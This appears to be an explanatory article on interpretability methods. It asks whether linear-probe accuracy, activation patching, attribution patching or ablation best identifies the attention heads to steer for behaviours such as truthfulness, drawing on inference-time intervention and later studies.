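# Does linear probe accuracy identify the attention heads that causally matter?

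## Attention heads, linear probes and interventions

Representation engineering methods change how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the vectors it computes while processing text, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into a reading step, which locates the activations that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and a control step, which edits them to push the model towards some outcome.

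Many of these methods edit attention heads, small units that operate in parallel within each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Much of the early work used LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Larger models have several thousand. Editing every head to change one behaviour, such as repeating popular misconceptions, risks disrupting the model's other behaviours, so researchers usually score all the heads and edit only the highest-ranked. A common score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to detect the relevant concept in the head's output. Researchers disagree about whether the heads with high scores are the ones the behaviour depends on.

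### What a head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. In every layer, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) add to it. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

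*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the work of an attention head into three steps. First, the head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix to get a short "value" vector for each token. Second, at the current position, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors of this token and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well each token's "key" vector matches the current position's "query" vector. Third, an output matrix maps this average back to the full width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. The head output is the vector after the second step, before the output matrix. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), the best-known method for steering heads chosen by classifier accuracy, measures and edits this vector.

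For a single token position, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write the effect of one layer as a sum:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} W_O^{l,h}\, a_l^h + \mathrm{MLP}_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The index $h$ runs from 1 to $H$, the number of heads in the layer. Head $h$ outputs $a_l^h$, a vector of $d_h = d/H$ numbers. The matrix $W_O^{l,h}$ is the head's $d \times d_h$ slice of the layer's output matrix, and $\mathrm{MLP}_l$ is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. In LLaMA-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and $d_h$ is 128, so each slice maps 128 numbers to 4,096.

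The equation omits normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a component uses it. It also doesn't show that the MLP term depends on the heads. The MLP works on the residual stream after the heads of the same layer have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A change to one head's output therefore reaches the next layer both directly, through $W_O^{l,h}$, and through the MLP's response to it. In some newer designs, such as Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys and values, but each head has its own output and its own slice of the output matrix, so the sum still holds.

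Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 numbers as the typical size of a head's output, against thousands for the residual stream of a large model, so a classifier trained on one head has few weights to fit. The contributions of the heads in a layer are also added together. Software usually stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but this gives the same result as multiplying each output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. An experimenter can therefore change one head's term in the sum without changing the others in that layer.

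Heads can also move information from one token to another, which the MLP cannot do. For this reason, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examines only heads in its search for the components that convey a task from worked examples in the prompt to the model's answer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, argue that this ability makes heads well suited to behaviours that are spread over a long response and that no single token displays, such as writing in verse.

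### Reading a label and changing an output

This section uses the same example to explain each tool. A model asked what shape medieval scholars thought the Earth was may correctly answer "round", or it may repeat a common misconception and answer "flat". The model's owner wants it to answer "round" and to improve in the same way on hundreds of similar questions.

**Linear probe.** The owner collects questions with both true and false answers, feeds each question and answer to the model, and records the output of one head at the last token. Every recording is a point in a space of 128 dimensions with the label "true" or "false". A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and guesses "true" if the total is above zero:

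$$\text{guess "true" if } \; w \cdot a_l^h + b > 0$$

Training changes $w$ and $b$ but not the model. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples (those not used in training) that the probe classifies correctly. If there are as many true answers as false ones, guessing scores 50%, so a probe that reliably does better shows that the label can be decoded from the head. Probing was already one of the prominent ways of analysing language models when Belinkov (2021) reviewed it in *Probing Classifiers*. It also takes little compute, because a single pass over the data records every head and the 1,024 classifiers are tiny.

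**Concept direction.** This is a direction in the same 128-dimensional space along which true and false answers differ. The probe supplies a candidate in its weight vector $w$. Another is the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average head output on false answers, $\mu_-$, to the average on true ones, $\mu_+$:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

Both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much stronger support for the claim that some concepts are encoded this way than that all are. Finding a direction also doesn't show that it matters because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, a difference of averages exists for every head, including heads with no effect on the answer.

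To **steer** the model, the owner adds a multiple of the concept direction to the head output while the model writes its answer, replacing $a_l^h$ with $a_l^h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because the output matrix is linear, this adds the same vector, $\alpha W_O^{l,h} v$, to the residual stream for every question. If the method works, "round" becomes more likely. Another form of steering overwrites the head output, for example with its average over true answers.

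In **ablation**, the owner removes the head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, then checks whether the model still answers "round". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that testing heads one at a time takes a separate evaluation for each. For LLaMA-7B, that means 1,024 runs over the test questions. Ablation also can't isolate one kind of information. If a head's output reflects that the text is in English, that it is a question and that it concerns history, ablation removes all three.

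**Activation patching** is more selective. Suppose the model answers "round" when the prompt asks for a historian's answer and "flat" when it asks for the popular legend. The owner runs the historian prompt and saves one head's output, then runs the legend prompt with the saved output replacing that head's own. The rest of the computation proceeds from there, and the owner measures how much probability moves from "flat" to "round". This change is the head's indirect effect. Features the two prompts share, such as language and topic, cannot produce it.

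However, the result of patching depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version shows where the model handles language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Similarly, patching between the historian and legend prompts might identify a head that responds to the requested persona, not to truth.

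Training a probe shows whether a classifier can read the label from a head's output, but finding out whether that output affects the model's behaviour requires an intervention that changes it. The probe's weights are fitted to find the label, and the model's later layers may not use the same information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) gave early evidence that models encode linguistic properties incidentally, without needing them for the task. Barez and colleagues still count "the model uses this property" among the claims that probing cannot support, and recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the head may hold the information in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

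Few people dispute that a head's probe accuracy differs from its causal importance, but researchers disagree about how much this matters when choosing heads. Li and colleagues made models markedly more truthful by steering the heads where probes were most accurate. However, *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports that, among highly ranked heads, probe rank has almost no correlation with the effect of removing the head.

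### Three senses in which a head can matter

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "causal", which different authors attach to different experiments.

A head matters under ablation if removing its contribution makes the behaviour fail, so that the model stops answering "round". It matters under patching if inserting its output from another run reproduces that run's behaviour, so that the model now answers "round" to the legend prompt. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues look for heads of this kind, which they call mediators. A head matters under steering if pushing its output along some direction changes the answer. Dutta and colleagues use a similar definition, calling a head causal if editing its activation changes the text the model generates.

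A head can pass one of these tests and fail another. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two imaginary circuits, which carry over to the example. In the first, two heads each supply a signal for "round", and either signal is enough. Ablating one head changes nothing because the other still supplies its signal, but patching either head into the legend run flips the answer. In the second, the later layers require both signals. Ablating either head breaks the answer, but patching one head alone has no effect because the other signal is still missing. Using only ablation would therefore miss both heads in the first circuit, and using only this kind of patching would miss both in the second.

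Real models contain versions of the first circuit. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little until an experimenter disables another head, then take over part of its work. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70%, so disabling the original head still has a visible effect, but a smaller one than it would have without the backup heads.

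The opposite mismatch also occurs. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used ablation to find heads in Llama-3-8B that mattered for questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd or even. For one of these heads, restoring its original output at the prompt's tokens reversed all the damage. But moving that output into a prompt that called for a different computation did not transfer the original computation, and the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by only 0.001. Quirke does not conclude that such heads carry nothing transferable, because no control established that the test would have detected it in this setting.

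Steering departs further from the model's normal operation than the other two. The experimenter constructs the added vector, and a large enough $\alpha$ can push the head's output to values it never takes in normal use. Later layers may respond to that output even if the head otherwise plays no part in the behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the model produces the behaviour. Failed steering is just as ambiguous, because the experimenter may have chosen the right head but the wrong direction.

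The relevant sense of "causally matter" depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants more true answers needs to know whether steering a head produces them, and can ignore whether the model relied on that head beforehand. Someone who claims that the model uses a head to produce true answers needs evidence from ablation or patching. High probe accuracy could be a fair guide to the effects of steering and a poor guide to what the model relies on, or the reverse, so an experiment on one sense does not settle the others.

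Researchers disagree about how to choose heads. Some consider probe accuracy a good enough guide, because steering the heads with the highest accuracy changes the model's behaviour. Others argue that heads should be chosen by their causal effect, either measured by intervening on each head or estimated from the model's gradients and weights. A third view is that neither test is enough alone, and that a claim about what a head does needs several kinds of evidence.

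## Choosing heads by probe accuracy, and the case for it

The view that probe accuracy is a good enough guide rests largely on inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues published in 2023. They had tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model wrote true answers. Part of this gap comes from the difference between the two tasks, because a probe that guesses is right about half the time. Still, the model seemed to hold information that did not reach its answers, and Li and colleagues tried to bring it out by steering the heads where probes were most accurate.

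### How ITI chooses and steers heads

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, and each question has several true and false reference answers. Li and colleagues rearranged it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false. They fed every pair to the model and recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole answer. They split the recordings 4:1 into training and validation sets and fitted one linear probe per head by logistic regression.

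Heads are ranked by their probes' accuracy on the validation set. The best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. Many heads in every layer scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and the high-scoring ones were mostly in the early and middle layers.

ITI steers the top $K$ heads and leaves the rest alone. For each chosen head, Li and colleagues computed a concept direction $v_l^h$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_l^h$ of the head's outputs along it. They tried several directions and settled on the mean-difference direction, which worked best. Whenever the model generates a token, each layer then computes

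$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h W_O^{l,h}\left(a_l^h + \alpha\, \sigma_l^h v_l^h\right) + \mathrm{MLP}_l$$

with $v_l^h$ set to zero for every head outside the top $K$. A search over settings, using a tenth of the questions, led to $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. When Li and colleagues later tuned the strength separately for each direction, the mean-difference direction did best at $\alpha = 20$.

With this direction, the probe is used only to rank the heads, and its weights are not part of the edit. Because the edit is the same for every text, a developer can store each layer's total, $\alpha \sum_h W_O^{l,h} \sigma_l^h v_l^h$, in the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) and run the steered model with almost no extra computation.

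ITI's shifts are large. If a head's outputs on true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 83.3% implies the two averages are at most about 1.4 standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 standard deviations is then more than ten times that distance. ITI therefore tests whether heads matter under steering, at values they rarely or never produce in normal use.

### What ITI achieved in 2023

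Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. The main score multiplies the two rates, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful but uninformative.

Li and colleagues chose heads and directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. The score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. With the same heads and directions, LLaMA-7B also gained 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of factual questions, so the edit's benefit was not limited to TruthfulQA.

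Even then, LLaMA-7B scored higher with worked examples in the prompt (49.5%) than with ITI (43.5%) when both methods used 5% of the questions. Combining them gave 51.4%. Increasing the steering strength past a certain point made the model reply "I have no comment" more and more often, and the main score fell.

### The original test of head selection

To test whether choosing heads was worthwhile, Li and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives. In the first, they steered every head. In the second, they joined the outputs of all the heads into one long vector, trained a single probe on it, and steered the 6,144 coordinates with the largest weights, the same number of coordinates as in 48 heads. They used the best value of $\alpha$ for each method.

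| What ITI steers | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| All heads | 35.4 | 37.1 | 2.19 |
| Single coordinates | 39.2 | 55.3 | 4.01 |
| Top heads by probe accuracy | 42.3 | 45.1 | 2.41 |

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means damage to its general abilities. Steering single coordinates produced the most true answers, but it nearly doubled the cross-entropy and made many answers uninformative. Steering whole heads gave a better balance.

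The top heads beat single coordinates by 3.1 points and all heads by 6.9, but variation between runs makes these margins less secure. An appendix gives the standard deviation of the main ITI score over five runs as 0.0495, without a unit. This is probably a fraction, which would make it about 5 points.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison doesn't show whether the chosen heads work better than another 48. It shows that steering a few heads can work better than steering all of them, but neither the main text nor the appendices include a trial with 48 random heads, or with 48 heads chosen by ablation or patching. Li and colleagues did test random directions, but in the same chosen heads.

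The ITI paper suggests that selecting whole heads may be a good heuristic for keeping the intervention sparse. It disclaims any mechanistic understanding of what ITI does to the model's internal representations, and it denies that ITI alone comes close to ensuring truthful answers. The stronger claim that the top heads are where the model handles truth goes beyond what the paper tested, though its conclusion does describe a subset of heads as seeming to play an outsized role.

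### Heads and whole layers

Most early representation engineering did not select heads. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) described the field and proposed a standard way of finding directions, called linear artificial tomography. The researcher first writes a template that directs the model's processing towards a concept, for example by asking how much honesty a statement contains, and fills it with varied statements. The researcher then runs the model on the filled templates and records a layer's activation vector, usually at the last token. Finally, the researcher pairs up the recordings, subtracts one of each pair from the other, and applies principal component analysis to the differences to find the direction along which they vary most.

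The result is a "reading vector" $r$. The dot product $r \cdot x$ scores how strongly the concept is present in a new activation $x$. Typically, 5 to 128 statements are enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, although Zou and colleagues used some labelled examples to pick the layer and the direction's sign.

This method reads whole layers because its developers took the pattern of activity across a layer as their basic unit of explanation. They deliberately chose a different approach from research that traces behaviour to individual neurons and the connections between them. On their approach, it makes little difference which head produced which part of the pattern.

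ITI applies the same idea of a concept direction to smaller units, and the two levels are connected by simple algebra. Because the heads' contributions add up, the average output of a layer's attention part on true answers differs from its average on false ones by

$$\sum_h W_O^{l,h}\left(\mu_+^{l,h} - \mu_-^{l,h}\right)$$

which is the sum of the differences for the separate heads. Choosing heads means dropping terms from this sum (ITI also rescales the terms it keeps). If the dropped terms are mostly noise, the remaining vector is a cleaner version of the layer's direction. If they carry signal, some of it is lost.

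Zou and colleagues look for more evidence than a successful reading before concluding that a model uses what was read. They evaluate a direction with four kinds of experiment. Correlation experiments test how well the direction predicts the concept on new data. Manipulation experiments strengthen or suppress the activity and look for a change in behaviour. Termination experiments remove the activity to see whether performance suffers, and recovery experiments then restore it to see whether performance returns. They warn that a method that reads a concept well may fail to control it. Under this scheme, probe accuracy is correlational evidence about each head, and ITI adds a manipulation of the 48 heads as a group. Li and colleagues ran no removal or recovery experiments on those heads.

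### The practice since ITI

Researchers still choose heads this way. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies the rule to sycophancy, here a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Steering the heads with the highest probe accuracy reduced sycophancy. In Gemma-3, the 32 top-ranked heads also attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, which includes the user's objection, while the 32 lowest-ranked heads spread their attention more evenly. This makes it plausible that the top-ranked heads play a role in sycophancy, though attention patterns are only correlational evidence.

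*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) kept ITI's ranking of heads but changed the steering directions. For each chosen head, the method sorts the outputs on true answers into several clusters, does the same for false answers, and matches the clusters in pairs. Each pair supplies one direction, and the model uses whichever suits the current input. Across six models, the better of two versions raised the TruthfulQA score by an average of 34.2% relative to the unsteered model, compared with 16.2% for ITI.

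Wang and colleagues also justify the ranking explicitly, arguing that steering a head whose probe does no better than chance injects noise. The algebra of ITI supports this. If a head's output carries no information about the label, its averages for the two classes differ only by accident. More data shrinks this difference, but ITI rescales it to length one, so it still pushes the head's output by $\alpha$ standard deviations in an arbitrary direction.

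It is less clear how much harm such pushes do. When Li and colleagues pushed their chosen heads in random directions, the score and the cross-entropy barely changed. Steering a few dozen noisy heads may just be wasted effort, with damage appearing only when the method steers hundreds. IDEEA's experiments don't settle this, because Wang and colleagues varied the number of heads, the number of clusters and the way of matching them, but always ranked heads by probe accuracy.

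Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, dispense with the classifier. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), starts from a concept vector $c$ in the residual stream. This can be a difference of averages or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts. SAMD scores each head by the average cosine similarity between $c$ and the vector the head adds to the residual stream, over a set $D$ of texts that express the concept:

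$$s_{l,h} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{p \in D} \cos\left(W_O^{l,h} a_l^h(p),\; c\right)$$

The method keeps the 3 to 10 heads with the highest scores. Su and colleagues steer the model by multiplying those heads' contributions by a constant. They found five heads for the concept "French" in a small Gemma 2 model and multiplied their contributions by −1. On 3,188 questions in French, the share of replies in French fell from 85% to under 2%. Amplifying five heads for a concept of reasoning raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.6% to 85.4% in one model and from 54.4% to 56.7% in another.

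SAMD and probing measure different things. A probe scores well if the head's output differs between the two classes in any direction, even one unrelated to $c$. SAMD scores a head highly if its contribution points along $c$ on texts that express the concept, even if it points the same way on all other texts. But both methods rank heads without intervening on them, and the "French" result shows that such a ranking can find a handful of heads with a very large effect under steering.

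### The case for ranking by accuracy

The strongest argument for choosing heads by probe accuracy starts with the computing time it saves. Wang and colleagues report that collecting activations from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one graphics processor, while evaluating one steering setting takes about half an hour. At that rate, steering each of 1,024 heads separately and judging the resulting answers would take more than 500 hours. Faster causal measures exist, but probing has the further advantage that the same activations also supply the steering directions.

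Data for probing is also easier to collect than data for activation patching. A probe needs only labeled examples, and Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 samples can be enough to find the heads and directions. Activation patching needs matched pairs of prompts, which are easy to write for questions with one-word answers but much harder to write for truthfulness across 38 categories of question, where true and false answers vary in length, wording and topic.

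The ranking also works as a filter. A probe accuracy near 50% is a good reason not to steer a head, since its mean-difference direction is probably noise. High accuracy still doesn't guarantee that steering the head will have an effect.

Choosing heads by probe accuracy may also cause fewer side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares heads ranked by how well their mean-difference directions classify examples with heads ranked by a "risk score" related to how steering disturbs the model's attention. It steers the heads' queries, not their outputs. On TruthfulQA, steering the high-risk heads changed behaviour more but also did more harm to the model's commonsense reasoning and mathematics. A developer who wants a moderate change with little damage could reasonably prefer the heads that classify well.

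Finally, steering with these heads has worked for several behaviours and in many models, which may be all an engineer needs.

### Whether the choice of heads deserves the credit

One objection to that last argument is that other heads might have worked just as well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises this problem for model editing in general. If changing a component produces the desired behaviour, that alone does not show that the component was necessary or the best one to change.

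In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran the control missing from the original work. They applied ITI to Alpaca using the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy, then repeated it with 16 random sets of 16 heads at a range of strengths. Choosing heads by probe accuracy did help with ITI's own edit. Editing the probe-selected heads gave clearly higher scores for truth and informativeness combined ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

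The results changed when Wang and Veitch replaced the mean-difference direction with a trained edit. They used training to search for the best edit at a given set of heads, rewarding the model for preferring true answers to false ones. At the probe-selected heads, this edit worked about as well as training without any restriction on heads. At random heads, it often worked equally well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched this performance, none of which had high probe accuracy.

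Wang and Veitch suggest that the two experiments disagree because of how ITI estimates its directions. ITI uses the same activations to rank heads and to compute their directions, so a head with low probe accuracy also gets a poorly estimated direction. Random heads may fail under ITI because of these poor directions, even though steering the same heads along better directions would succeed.

Their trained edit is less local than it first appears, however. In each layer it adds

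$$\left(u_l \cdot o_l\right) \sum_{h} W_O^{l,h}\, b_l^h$$

where $o_l$ is the stacked output of all the heads in the layer, and training adjusts both $u_l$ and $b_l^h$. Wang and Veitch set $b_l^h$ to zero outside the chosen heads, which restricts where the edit writes. They describe no such restriction on $u_l$, which sets the strength of the push for each input. An edit at a random head could therefore draw on information in its neighbours, including heads with accurate probes. This weakens the conclusion that random heads are just as good in themselves, but the experiment still shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the model handles truth in the edited heads.

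The results are fairly encouraging for engineers who plan to add mean-difference directions, as most users of ITI do. They are evidence that choosing heads by probe accuracy works better than choosing them at random, but they cover only one model and one benchmark, and random selection is a weak baseline. This evidence reveals very little about which heads the model relies on to answer truthfully.

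### Where the ranking breaks down

Choosing heads by probe accuracy assumes that heads differ measurably in accuracy. The validation set in the original cross-validation contained roughly 590 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% had a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to separate strong heads from useless ones, but not to rank heads with similar accuracies.

Ranking heads by probe accuracy can fail completely when the labels are easier to predict. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests ITI on Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, using five instruction-following tasks with 40 validation examples each. The median head scored 100%. In one task, which called for a fixed ending, 650 heads classified every example correctly. ITI steers only 48 heads, so it chose them by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, and the steered model succeeded on 0% of test cases. A larger validation set would break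 some ties, but the main problem is that almost any head can tell such examples apart. *RealControlBench* recommends using harder probe examples and choosing heads by their measured effect on held-out data.

Choosing heads by probe accuracy is also difficult when the signal is weak and widely spread. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports training a small neural network as a probe on each of a model's 960 heads to predict a measure of answer correctness. The best 48 heads held only 15.8% of the total predictive signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. These totals probably overstate what a small selection misses, because they count the same information once for every head that carries it. In LLaMA-7B, a probe on all the heads together reached 84.4% accuracy, barely better than the best single head. Even so, when hundreds of heads are similarly informative,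 accuracy gives little reason to prefer any particular 48.

In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem with probes is that they rank heads by how well the heads detect a property, rather than how strongly they write it into the residual stream. The researchers found that many heads carried a readable signal but only a few wrote strongly in the relevant directions. Their method takes the directions that make the model output a small set of concept-related words, and scores a head by how well those directions account for its contribution.

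Tallini and colleagues compared their method with ITI at the same number of heads, on three models and three tasks: reducing toxicity, turning film reviews negative and reducing sycophancy. Their full method had the stronger effect in eight of the nine cases. ITI reduced toxicity by 57% in one model but increased it in the other two. The full method also restricts the steering direction, but a version that changes only the choice of heads still beat ITI in seven cases. They tuned the steering strength of their own method on validation data but used the previously published range for ITI, so some of the advantage may come from stronger steering rather than better heads.

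## Choosing heads by causal effect, and the case for it

LocUS ranks heads by what they write into the residual stream, without testing what happens when a head's output changes. Other researchers think such a test should decide which heads to steer. They score each head by how much the model's answer changes when they intervene on the head, or by an estimate of that change.

The approach comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied it to gender bias in language models, with the model's internal components as the third variable. In 2022, Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues intervened on heads to study how OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Alice",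 the indirect object. This task remains a standard test for new ways of ranking heads.

### Activation patching

To rank heads by activation patching, a researcher first needs a number $M(p)$ that measures the behaviour on a prompt $p$, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The indirect effect of head $h$ in layer $l$ is the average change in this number over $N$ prompts:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{l,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[M\big(p_i \mid a_l^h \leftarrow \tilde a_{l,i}^h\big) - M(p_i)\Big]$$

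The arrow means that the researcher replaces the head's output on prompt $p_i$ with $\tilde a_{l,i}^h$, a value from another run, and then recomputes the later layers.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues used a version for answers of a single token. Their prompts give ten worked examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, followed by a new word. They damaged each prompt by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the task. They then restored one head at a time and recorded how much probability returned to the correct answer $y$:

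$$\mathrm{CIE}_{l,h} = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_l^h \leftarrow \bar a_l^h\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde p\big)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the damaged prompt and $\bar a_l^h$ is the head's average output over many undamaged prompts for the same task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) applies the same formula to newer models but damages the questions instead of the answers. For example, "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →" becomes "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", and the score is how much the probability of "Dirty" recovers.

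Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over tasks and kept the top 10 of 448 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the top 20 of 1,024 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They added up the average outputs of the ten GPT-J heads and inserted the total into the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On prompts with no examples, this raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Inserting the average of the whole residual stream instead raised it only to 9.5%.

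For behaviours such as writing in verse, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score whole responses in their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM). They write an original prompt that asks for prose and a contrasting prompt that asks for verse, and the model produces a response to each, $r_-$ and $r_+$. They then run the original prompt with one head's output taken from the contrasting prompt, and compare how likely the two responses have become:

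$$\mathrm{IE}_{l,h} = \log \pi\big(r_+ \mid p,\, a_l^h \leftarrow \tilde a_l^h\big) - \log \pi\big(r_- \mid p,\, a_l^h \leftarrow \tilde a_l^h\big)$$

The log-probability of a response, $\log \pi$, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Unlike the general formula, this one doesn't subtract the value without the patch. That value is the same for every head for a given pair of prompts, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues average the scores over 50 pairs of nearly identical prompts for each behaviour. To study refusal, for instance, they change "plant a flower" to "plant a bomb".

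### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each head on each prompt pair. With 1,024 heads and 50 pairs, that is 51,200 patched passes, plus up to 100 ordinary passes to record the replacement values and the baseline.

Attribution patching replaces the patched passes with a linear estimate. Patching moves a head's output from $a$ to $a + \delta$, where $\delta = \tilde a - a$ is the difference between the two runs. If $M$ changes roughly in a straight line over that distance, then

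$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each number in the head's output. One backward pass, which developers also use to train models, computes this gradient for all heads at once. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, so 50 pairs take 150 passes instead of 51,200. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the saving in computation is roughly 250-fold. GCM has to process two responses per pair, which raises both totals by up to a factor of two.

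The estimate can be inaccurate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared it with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error on the indirect-object task was 15–22% of the range of true effects, depending on the model. On factual recall it was 42–69%. Factual recall is more similar to truthfulness than the indirect-object task is, which is a reason for caution about using unchecked estimates to steer truthfulness.

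Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component, whose response to a large change is far from a straight line. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this can hide an important component:

- **Saturated attention.** When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, small changes barely move it, so the gradient is almost zero. A full swap may still move it a long way. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly, but only for patches to a head's queries and keys. A patch to a head's output can run into the same problem in a later head.
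- **Cancellation.** Suppose a head raises $M$ by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the second part is off by a tenth, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and to average the sizes of the results. In a 32-layer model this brings the cost for 50 pairs to about 1,750 passes.

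*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that, for connections between components rather than the components themselves, estimated effects fit the true effects only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and are about twice as large.

However, choosing heads requires only a good ranking, and the rankings are more accurate than the estimates themselves. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang found that the top 20 heads by attribution included 19 of the true top 20. The missing head should have ranked 7th but came 27th, because attribution understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. On a number-comparison task, the estimated top five included only 70% of the model's true top five.

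The simplest safeguard is to use attribution as a filter. Kramár and colleagues recommend running exact patching on the highest-ranked components, in order, to weed out false positives. If a researcher checks the top 100 of 1,024 heads on all 50 pairs, the total is 5,150 passes, about a tenth of what patching every head would take. A shortlist that long can include heads that attribution ranks a little too low. To check whether the shortlist has missed any large effects, they patch random groups of the remaining components together.

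More elaborate corrections seem less useful for choosing heads. Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the estimate, which cut the error on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 8%. By their count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured the error on a few prompts and used it to correct the averages over many others, since a head's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads in two Qwen models, this reduced the error on factual recall by 75–79%, but in one of the models it increased the error on the indirect-object task by 52%. They found no clear improvement in identifying the ten most important heads, and where the correction helped, it was worth the extra computation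 only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. With 50 pairs, exact patching of a shortlist is the better use of computing time.

### Ablation and learned gates

An ablation score is the drop in $M$ when the researcher ablates a head, and it needs no second prompt. Kadem and Zheng trace its use on attention heads to 2019, when Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of Google's early language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Exact ablation takes as much compute as patching, at one run per head and prompt, but the same linear estimate applies. When the ablation sets the output to zero, the change $\delta$ is $-a$, the head's whole output with its sign reversed.

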